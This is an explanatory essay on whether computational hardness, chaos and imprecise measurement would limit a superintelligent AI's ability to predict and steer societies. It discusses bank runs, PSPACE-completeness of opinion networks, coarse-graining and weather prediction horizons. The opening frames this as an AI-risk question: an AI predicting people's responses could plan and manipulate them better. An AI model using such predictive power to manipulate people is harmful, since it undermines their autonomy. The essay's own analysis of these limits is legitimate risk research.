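# Would computational intractability limit a powerful AI's ability to model complex societies?

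## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Forecasters try to predict what markets, electorates and countries will do, with mixed success. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask whether a machine with far more computing power than anyone has today could do much better. The answer matters because plans depend on forecasts. An AI that could predict how a society would respond to each of its possible actions could plan far better than any human, by testing long sequences of actions in advance and keeping the ones that work. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point about a single person, who is easier to manipulate if the manipulator can predict how they will respond to anything they see or hear.

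A problem is computationally intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast with the problem's size to be practical. Intractability may limit a powerful AI's ability to model complex societies, but some other possible limits would remain even if computers were infinitely fast.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the hopeful view in 1814. His *Essay on probabilities* imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could calculate the consequences. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Laplace made no exception for people. He thought that uncaused choice was an illusion and that chance was only a name for human ignorance. His evidence came from astronomy, where Edmond Halley had correctly predicted a comet's return decades ahead. But a comet, unlike a society, obeys a few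 known laws and does not respond to predictions about it.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala argues that uncertain data, an uncertain model and the available computing time limit the accuracy of any long-term prediction, and expects similar limits for predictions about human societies. These limits correspond to Laplace's three requirements (the positions, the forces and the power to analyse them), each of which is only partly met in practice. Sotala adds that the existence of limits does not mean that humans are close to them. Sources disagree about how much the limits would matter for an AI's power. Heninger and Johnson expect them to hold back even a superintelligence in some domains, while *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments prove too much, since they would apply equally to humans.

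### Prediction, simulation and steering

A prediction is a statement of what will happen or how likely something is to happen. Simulation means running a model of a system step by step to see what it does. Steering means acting repeatedly on a system to bring about an outcome, adjusting the actions as results come in. Someone can be much better at one of these than at another, as a bank run shows, though people often treat them as one ability.

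Banks make long-term loans but let depositors withdraw their money at any time. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes how a rumour can start a bank run. When savers hear that many others are about to withdraw, they rush to get their money out first, whether or not the rumour is true. The bank then has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which may cause it to fail.

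Predicting which banks will fail does not require simulating this process. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses balance sheets from about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. It fits simple regressions to accounting figures such as solvency and reliance on expensive funding. When a bank that failed within the next year was compared with one that did not, the regression gave the failing bank the higher risk score about 86% of the time in the era before federal deposit insurance, and between 90% and 95% of the time in the modern era. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

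Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, did nearly the opposite. They built an agent-based model, which is a simulation of many individual actors that each follow their own rules. The actors are depositors. A language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce plausible continuations of it, determines whether each depositor withdraws or stays, given what that depositor has learned about the bank and read from others. The simulation helps explain how runs develop. With the banks' finances held fixed, more connections among depositors made runs more likely and faster. In a scenario modelled on the spring of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and then First Republic failed, the simulated banks failed in the same order. But Rajan and Ruaño tuned that scenario with data from the crisis itself, and they say the result is "not a calibrated forecast".

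Steering can work where nobody can forecast the particular event. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 why runs happen, but, as Correia and colleagues note, their model does not predict when. Deposit insurance makes the timing matter much less. Savers who know that the state guarantees their money have little reason to join a rush, at this bank or any other. In the data of Correia and colleagues, deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13% just before failure in the years without insurance, and by 2% in the years with it. The insurer needs one general prediction, about how insured savers behave, and does not need to know where the next rumour will start. (Insurance may also encourage banks to gamble, so the steering has to continue.)

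The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a case of prediction without steering. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Management had no workable plan for finding the cash, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. *Bank Regulation*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that the deposit insurer and the Federal Reserve judged more runs likely if uninsured deposits were not guaranteed. The government guaranteed them, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme on 12 March. The evidence that the guarantee worked is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the officials' judgement shows that steering needs a prediction of what would probably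 follow from each available action, so that the actions can be compared. This may be far easier than forecasting the whole economy.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as prediction, which anyone can score against what happens, and steering, which leaves open which outcome to aim for. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that this definition merges two separate abilities, since a map application can predict commute times but can't clear the traffic.

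### Five obstacles

Five things could stop an AI from foreseeing what a society will do, and faster computers bear on them very differently.

1. Too much computation. A forecaster may know the rules and the present state and still need too long to work out what follows. Thirty depositors who each stay or withdraw can do so in about a billion combinations, and every further depositor doubles the number. Faster computers help in principle, but where there is no short cut they help little: a machine a thousand times faster could check every combination for about ten more depositors.
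2. Imprecise knowledge of the present. Nobody has a record of what every depositor owns, owes and heard this morning. Faster computers do not supply missing measurements. Better measurement does, although chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time, can use up even large improvements quickly.
3. Wrong or missing rules of behaviour. No one has found the law by which a worried saver decides to withdraw. Faster computers help in part, since they can fit and test more candidate rules, but only against whatever data exist.
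4. Genuine chance. Some outcomes may depend on nothing that anyone could have known beforehand. Faster computers cannot remove this uncertainty; at most they help to get the probabilities right.
5. People reacting to the forecast. A supervisor who announces that a bank will probably fail on Friday may cause it to fail on Wednesday. A faster computer might work out the reaction as well, but for a public forecast that helps only if some announcement stays true once people have heard it.

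The last of these already bears on the bank data. Correia and colleagues point out that alert depositors would have withdrawn from weak banks as soon as the accounts looked bad, which would have made the failures harder to predict. They infer that depositors are often slow to react. So the 86% is probably partly due to few people acting on such forecasts, and we could not assume the same if a widely trusted AI made them.

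Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, break down forecasting error along similar lines. In words, their formula is:

outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from better-measured outcomes + gain from better-measured inputs + chance

Everything except chance is counted as reducible. The formula covers imprecise knowledge, wrong rules and chance quite well. It has no separate term for computing time, and it assumes the statistical pattern stays the same over time, but people can change that pattern by reacting to forecasts.

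### One person, one event, a distribution, an average

Whether a society is predictable depends on what the forecaster wants to predict about it. The target may be one person's behavior, such as whether a customer will withdraw her savings on Thursday, or a single event, such as whether a bank will fail within the year. It may also be a distribution of outcomes, such as the probabilities of no bank failures, of one to five, and of more than five. Or it may be a long-run average. Correia and colleagues report that 19% of the national banks in existence between 1863 and 1934 failed at some point in that period, but a depositor can learn very little about any one bank from that figure. Predictability also depends on how the question is worded. Yan and Rahal observe that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the third election from now, and that whether somebody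 will have a child is easier to predict than when.

Averages are often easier to predict than individual outcomes because individual surprises cancel out. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans, each with a 2% chance of default, and no default affects the chance of another. Nobody can say which borrowers will default, but the total will fall between 172 and 228 about 95% of the time. This cancelling depends heavily on independence. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). If every pair of these loans had a correlation of just 0.01, because all the borrowers live in the same economy, the expected number of defaults would still be 200, but the typical deviation from it would rise from 14 to about 141. People share employers, news and fashions, and they copy each other, so a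 forecaster cannot assume that a population will be predictable just because it is large.

The outcome of a process can also be easier to predict than its steps. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

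Forecasters take advantage of the regularity of averages by coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few averages or totals instead of all its parts. The regressions in *Failing Banks*, for example, describe a bank with thousands of customers by a handful of ratios. Coarse-graining reduces the computation and measurement needed, and it works as long as the discarded detail has little effect on the totals. For chaotic systems, Heninger and Johnson require the small-scale behaviour to have predictable statistics, even if its particulars are unpredictable. A coarse description can fail when a few parts of the system have a large effect, as in the bank runs of March 2023. Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing run-like outflows at 22 banks. A small number of large depositors drove those runs, so a model of the average depositor would have missed them.

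### How to score a forecast, and the best possible score

Many of the studies of social prediction report a number called R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. It is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose four banks lose 2, 4, 6 and 8% of their deposits, and a forecaster predicted 4, 4, 6 and 6%. The average loss is 5%, and the squared differences from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The forecaster's squared errors are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predicting 5% for every bank would score 0.

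Correlation is a less strict measure than R². Predictions of 12, 14, 16 and 18 for the same banks would have a correlation of 1 with the true figures, because they rise by the same amounts. Their R² would be −19, because every prediction is ten points too high. A high correlation therefore shows that a method ranks and spaces cases well, but its predictions may still be far too high or too low overall.

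The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy that any method could reach with a given set of information. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, show how to express it as an R². The ceiling depends on how much outcomes still vary among cases that look identical on the available information. If that leftover variation is 40% of the total, no method using the same information can achieve an R² above 0.6. The leftover variation is close to zero for a comet's return and nearly total for a die roll, where even a perfect forecaster can give only the odds.

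In practice, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier study of cascades on Twitter, the chains of reposts that carry a message from user to user. The study's best model reached an R² of only about 0.34 for the size of single cascades, although predicted and actual sizes agreed on average with an R² of about 0.98. Martin and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign that at least part of the error comes from chance in the process itself. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast can be right on average and still leave out useful information. For example, a forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be right on average, but a barometer would still improve the forecast.

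*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to estimate such ceilings, recommends pursuing better algorithms only when the best current method falls well short of the ceiling. Yan and Rahal doubt that anyone can locate the final ceiling, because nobody can know that all the reducible error has been removed, and new kinds of data keep arriving. They are right that a ceiling applies only to the information used to estimate it. But on their view, no failure of prediction could count against the hope that future data will do better. A low R² alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster lacked measurements, had the wrong rules or was limited by chance, and only the first two leave room for improvement.

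## Proofs that predicting a social system can be computationally hard

A mathematical proof can isolate a single obstacle to prediction, whereas a poor forecast could have failed for any of several reasons. The clearest example is a proof about a model society in which the forecaster knows every rule of behaviour, every link between people and everyone's current opinion. Nothing happens by chance and nobody reacts to the forecast, so any remaining difficulty comes from computation.

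### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work needed to solve it grows with its size, n. Polynomial growth, such as n^2, is usually manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2^n, is not. When n rises from 50 to 100, n^2 goes from 2,500 to 10,000, while 2^n goes from about 10^15 to about 10^30.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

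PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win. To answer that, a program may have to follow every reply to every move, but it can erase each line of play before it tries the next.

P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most experts believe that the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he did not expect to see in his lifetime a proof, "by man or machine", that P and NP differ.

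A problem is hard for a class if polynomial-time programs can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for everything in PSPACE. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters meets all the conditions. In the standard PSPACE-complete problem, two players take turns setting the letters in such a list, one trying to meet all the conditions and the other trying to break one, and the question is who can force a win.

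### Copying the majority

Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*, studied people who hold one of two opinions and follow certain others. At each step, everyone updates at the same time, and each person switches opinion if more than half of the people they follow disagree with them.

Suppose Ben follows Ana, Cai follows Ben, Dee follows Cai, and Ana follows Dee. At the start, only Ana says yes. Everyone takes the opinion of the one person they follow, so the yes travels around the ring forever. Now suppose Ana also follows Eli, who follows nobody and so never changes. Ana then switches only when Dee and Eli both disagree with her. The table gives the opinions of Ana, Ben, Cai and Dee, in that order.

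| Step | Without Eli | Eli says no | Eli says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y N N N | Y N N N | Y N N N |
| 1 | N Y N N | N Y N N | Y Y N N |
| 2 | N N Y N | N N Y N | Y Y Y N |
| 3 | N N N Y | N N N Y | Y Y Y Y |
| 4 | Y N N N | N N N N | Y Y Y Y |

One extra person, whom only Ana follows, turns an endless loop into a consensus, and his opinion decides which consensus it is.

Four people have only 16 possible combinations of opinions, but 300 people have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Each combination determines the next, so the network must come to rest or start repeating itself within as many steps as there are combinations. This can take a very long time. If 100 people form nine separate rings like the one above, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 members, and each ring starts with a single yes, the whole pattern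 first repeats after 223,092,870 steps.

In that example, a forecaster can see at once that the opinions will never settle. Chistikov and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given network settles from given opinions is PSPACE-complete, so there is no such easy way to tell in general. The easy half of the proof is showing that the problem is in PSPACE. A computer can run the network while storing only the current opinions and a count of the steps.

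For the other half, they built a computer out of people who each copy the majority opinion among those they follow. A pair of people with opposite opinions stores one bit, with yes-no standing for true and no-yes for false. They needed pairs because copying can't turn a yes into a no, but swapping the two members of a pair turns true into false. They made logic gates by choosing whom each person follows. For example, someone who follows three people, one of whom always says no, will say yes only if the other two do, which makes an AND gate. Layers of gates compute the next contents of the computer's memory from the present contents and feed the result back to the start.

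The last component, an alarm, can consist of only four people who all follow each other, two saying yes and two saying no. Each disagrees with two of the others and agrees with one, so all four switch at every step while the computer runs. If the computer halts, the two members of some pair come to agree. A chain of further pairs spreads this agreement to the alarm, whose members then agree too and bring everyone else to the same opinion. The network therefore settles if and only if the computer halts, and deciding whether a computer with limited memory ever halts is PSPACE-complete.

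The construction works even if each person follows at most six others, apart from the influence of the alarm. The result extends to models in which people have different thresholds or trust some friends more than others. Chistikov and colleagues also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide, from the links alone, whether any starting opinions would keep a network from settling. Checking each community separately is not enough, because they give an example of two groups that always settle on their own but may not settle once one influences the other.

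Some kinds of network are easy to predict. If influence never runs in a circle, opinions settle within as many steps as the longest chain of followers. If all influence is mutual, opinions either settle or begin alternating between two states, as in the alarm example, within a polynomial number of steps. The hard cases need one-way influence that runs in circles. Online platforms where people follow strangers allow this, but the actual links on such a platform may not form a hard case.

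### What a perfectly rational person should believe

The people in the copying model are simple, but it is still hard to compute what happens to them collectively. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues instead modelled perfectly rational people, who draw every valid conclusion from what others say. These people want to know whether something is true, such as whether an asset's price will rise. Each gets a private clue and then repeatedly tells their neighbours which answer they think more likely. Everyone is honest and knows the whole network and how reliable each clue is.

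The first two announcements are easy to compute. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and Yuna's clue points to yes while her two friends announce no. Each clue shifts the odds by a factor of 7 to 3 toward the answer it points to. One clue for yes and two for no make the odds of yes 3 to 7, so Yuna should assign yes a 30% probability and announce no.

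At the third announcement this simple calculation breaks down. Yuna's friends have now heard from their own friends, some of whom she cannot see, and both of her friends may have listened to the same person. To avoid counting one clue twice, she has to consider which combinations of clues across the network could have produced everything she has heard. Hązła and colleagues proved that her problem is NP-hard at this point and that it becomes PSPACE-hard as the number of rounds grows. (They could not call it PSPACE-complete, because the obvious method of solving it needs exponential memory as well as exponential time.)

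Estimating Yuna's belief roughly is just as hard as computing it exactly. In the networks that Hązła and colleagues construct, she should end up almost certain of yes or almost certain of no, and it is PSPACE-hard to tell which, so the hardness is not limited to cases where the evidence is finely balanced. Their clues have extreme reliabilities, some exponentially close to perfect, but they also show that a fixed list of at most fifty kinds of clue is enough. A more serious objection seems to be that the announcements Yuna hears in the proof have to match a long list of specifications, which would almost never happen by accident.

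Other versions of the model are easy to compute. Hązła and colleagues cite one that takes only polynomial time, in which people reveal their exact degrees of belief and the clues follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They also cite a proof that in large networks with mutual influence, under certain conditions on the clues, rational people almost always end up agreeing on the truth. A forecaster who knew the truth could then predict the final consensus without being able to compute what any one person should say along the way.

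A similar result in game theory concerns Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one if players may randomise. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but finding it may take exponentially many steps. Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people are in equilibrium. If no computer can find the equilibrium of some large game in a reasonable time, the players probably have not found it either.

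### What a forecaster actually has to compute

Real people do not solve PSPACE-hard problems, so a forecaster need only model what they do instead. Hązła and colleagues present their theorem partly as support for economic models in which people follow simple rules of thumb. Their theorem and the one about Nash equilibria both concern ideal reasoning, so most of the difficulty they pose for forecasting disappears when people use such rules. The difficulty shown by the copying theorem remains, because the people in it do nothing harder than counting.

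Running the copying model forward takes little computation. If 300 people follow six others each and update once a day, a year takes 657,000 comparisons, which a phone can do in a moment. The hard problem is predicting the network's eventual state, which may take exponentially many steps to appear. At one step a day, 2^300 steps would take about 2 × 10^90 days, and nobody needs a forecast that far ahead when the universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old. Simulating real people would take far more computation per step, but that amount does not grow exponentially with the number of days.

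Steering the system brings back some of the difficulty, even over short periods. Suppose an organiser wants to persuade 10 of the 300 people so that as many as possible say yes after a month. Testing one choice takes little computation, but there are about 1.4 × 10^18 choices. Searches like this are typical of NP. A good choice may still be much easier to find than the best one. For a common model of how products and rumours spread, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos showed in 2003 that an organiser who picks people one at a time, always choosing the person who adds the most reach, can achieve at least about 63% of the best possible reach.

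In that model, each new convert gets one chance to persuade each follower, with a fixed probability of success. Computing exactly how many people a rumour will reach on average is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. But a forecaster can approximate the answer by running the model repeatedly and averaging the results. About 18,500 runs are enough, whatever the size of the network, to estimate the expected share of the population reached to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. So a quantity that is hard to compute exactly can still be easy to estimate accurately enough for practical use.

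All of these theorems concern the worst case. A problem can be PSPACE-complete even if most of its instances are easy, and the networks in the proofs are specially constructed and don't resemble ordinary groups of friends. Chistikov and colleagues leave open how hard random networks are. Similarly, Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the NP problem instances that people care about. But nobody has proved that real societies are easy cases, so the theorems don't establish whether predicting them is hard or easy.

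### Irreducibility and coarse descriptions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram made the broader claim that many systems in nature are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find their state after a million steps than to work through every step. A forecaster with the exact rules and a fast enough computer could still simulate such a system faster than it runs, but could not skip any steps.

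Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, some produce patterns that look random, and one, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that scientists seldom want every detail. They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, discarding some of the information in each block and checking whether the blocks obeyed a rule of their own.

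Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The result looks random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are, then three steps later a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. Solid black stretches therefore lose one block at each end every three steps, so a stretch of nine blocks is gone after fifteen steps. Anyone can predict this without running the automaton, though not the fine pattern around it.

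Sornette (2008) extends the reply to societies in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*. He calls the irreducibility theorems "useless for most practical purposes" because nearly all sciences predict coarse-grained properties. *Prediction* (2010) makes the same argument using the example of air in an office. The room holds about 10^25 molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physicists predict the pressure and temperature of gases very well.

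Sornette is right that irreducible details need not prevent useful forecasts, but his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He reports that rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system when coarse-grained. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that has been proved irreducible, but they call the predictable version they found trivial. It captures only the fact that one particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Rule 146 has a more informative coarse version, but nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 of the 256 rules, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

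The copying theorem is a further reason for caution about coarse-graining. In the network that Chistikov and colleagues build, everyone ends up agreeing if the computer halts, and the alarm stays evenly split if it does not. Whether everybody will eventually agree is about as coarse a question as one can ask about a society, and in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard. Coarse-graining therefore helps only where somebody has found totals that follow a simple law. The accounting ratios that predict bank failures are a successful example, but they are little evidence that revolutions or fashions can be predicted in the same way.

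### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026, AI refuted an assumption that many other hardness results depended on. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Fortnow's post "The Exponential Time Refutation" describes the algorithm that OpenAI announced, along with a computer-checked proof, and notes that Anthropic later released its own paper. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, leaving out constant factors in the exponent. That exponent grows almost as fast as n, but its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, which refutes the hypothesis. The result also refutes a stronger version, known as SETH.

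The results that lose support are conditional ones of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem needs at least this much time". One of them implied that the obvious method for finding k mutual friends among n people, which takes about n^k steps, is essentially the best possible. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, though the argument for them no longer holds. Others are now known to be false. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the faster algorithms carry over to problems such as finding the largest group in which no two people are linked. They do not carry over to every problem in NP, and Fortnow notes that they give no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

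*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old lower bounds survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. For 3-SAT with n variables, the hypothesis rules out any method that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, or the same with any other fixed power below 1. The difference is modest, since for 10,000 variables 2^(n^0.99) is still about 2^9,120.

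The PSPACE-completeness result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted. Completeness is a fact about translations between problems, and Chistikov and colleagues proved it without assuming that any problem is hard. Concluding that no fast method exists does require an assumption, namely that P and PSPACE differ. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it, and a faster method for 3-SAT does not contradict it if the method still takes more than polynomial time. The same holds for the results about rational belief, Nash equilibria and the spread of influence, each with its own class in place of PSPACE.

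The refutation also did not give forecasters a faster tool. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that Anthropic's approach gains nothing for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

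## Chaos and how far ahead better measurement can see

In the copying network, the forecaster knew everyone's opinion exactly, but the computation was hard. Chaos can make forecasting hard even when the computation is easy, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly and small errors in it grow exponentially.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is wrong by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the average growth rate, also called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. That happens at the time T for which δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

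T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon when Δ is the error of a forecast that only uses historical averages. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An error doubles in about 0.69 Lyapunov times.

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Making every measurement a thousand times more precise raises T by ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days. (A thousand is about 2^10, and ten doublings take 20 days.) A second thousandfold improvement, such as replacing instruments accurate to a ten-thousandth of a degree with ones accurate to a ten-millionth, adds only another 20 days. The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision, whereas halving λ doubles it. Forecasters can rarely slow a system down, but they can sometimes choose to predict a quantity whose errors grow more slowly.

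### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out a simple case for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He asked how far ahead anyone can predict which of three round disks a pinball will hit as it moves among them without friction. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the others.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls' paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, that is 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

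If each bounce multiplies the error in a ball's position by five, 12 bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of the disks the ball bounces off, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could miss it completely.

A faster computer would not help, because following the path takes only school geometry and each extra bounce requires only about 0.7 more decimal digits in the arithmetic. Better instruments would help only a little. A machine that could measure the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre could predict about five bounces, and measuring it 100,000 times more precisely would add about seven more.

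| Improvement in precision | Extra days, if errors double every two days | Extra bounces in pinball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 | 8.6 |

AI Impacts calls 12 bounces a limit in principle, on the mistaken grounds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10^-17 metres, which is ten million times finer than an atom. But that extra precision would let us predict only about ten more bounces, even if we ignore the constant jiggling of the atoms in the disks.

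### Superintelligence without omniscience

Heninger and Johnson turn this reasoning into a general argument about AI. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. Some uncertainty about the present will always remain, because instruments have finite precision, calculations are rounded, outside influences intrude, and heat and quantum effects add noise. A chaotic system amplifies this uncertainty until detailed prediction fails. So there are some tasks that even a superintelligence cannot do very well.

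The argument is sound for any truly chaotic system, but it does not establish where the limit on prediction lies. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that a machine could be far from omniscient and still far ahead of humans, and that an agent can often avoid situations it cannot predict, as good pinball players do by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

Heninger and Johnson also distinguish between chaos with stable statistics and chaos whose statistics themselves change unpredictably. A simple example of the first kind starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so an initial error of one in a million ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. But from almost any starting point, x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time, so a forecaster who has lost track of x can still give the right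 odds of finding it there.

If the multiplier is 3.83 instead of 4, x usually settles after a while into repeating 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, and never falls below 0.1 again. If the multiplier varied unpredictably between such values, the odds calculated for 4 would be useless too. Heninger and Johnson call this kind of chaos non-stationary. They call chaos multistable if its long-run statistics depend on where it started. They argue that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict the statistics in either case, although it might find a few patterns that people have missed.

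For a society, this distinction probably matters more than how far ahead individual events can be predicted. Planners can often work with odds, as insurers do, provided the odds stay stable.

### What decades of weather forecasting gained

Weather is the best-measured chaotic system that people regularly try to predict. In 2015 Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that forecasts had gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. For much of that time, the fastest supercomputers got roughly a thousand times faster each decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that the steady gain comes from applying exponentially more computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

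This is only part of the explanation, because satellites also improved the measurements. The effects of computing and measurement are hard to separate, because forecasters use computers to combine millions of scattered observations with the previous forecast into one estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. More computing power therefore also reduces δ. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the doubling time of errors in present-day forecasts at about one day. At that rate, halving the starting error every decade would give forecasters an extra day per decade. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds somewhat slower error growth in AI weather models, with doubling times of 33 to 37 hours.

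Forecasters also learned to predict odds by running an ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting points that are all consistent with the measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 simulations, and if it rains on Saturday in 35 of them, the forecaster can announce a 70% chance of rain. Averaging the runs also removes the details on which they disagree. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate that ensembles keep some skill for about 23 days, so Heninger and Johnson's remark that weather simulations become useless after about ten days is too pessimistic for ensembles.

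An ensemble needs realistic spread, because if its runs stay too close together, the forecaster will be overconfident. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, compared the ECMWF ensemble with four AI systems that generate ensembles by drawing random numbers. The spread at large scales grew realistically in all four. At scales of around 400 km, one system, NeuralGCM, started with far too little spread and did not catch up. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models in general struggle with the fast early growth of small errors. But the other three systems started with about as much small-scale spread as the atmosphere allows, so the comparison could hardly have shown whether they have this problem. The comparison also covered only one starting date.

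### Why there may be a two-week limit

According to the horizon formula, a forecaster can predict any distance ahead by making δ small enough. But many meteorologists believe that no single weather forecast can be reliable much beyond two weeks, however good the measurements.

Vonich and Hakim trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from there. Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason in 1969. In a system with motion on many scales, small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales. Selz and Craig use the name "butterfly effect" only for this process. In their account, a tiny disturbance first grows in storm clouds and scrambles the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. It then spreads outward through waves in the air and finally grows into differences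 between whole weather systems.

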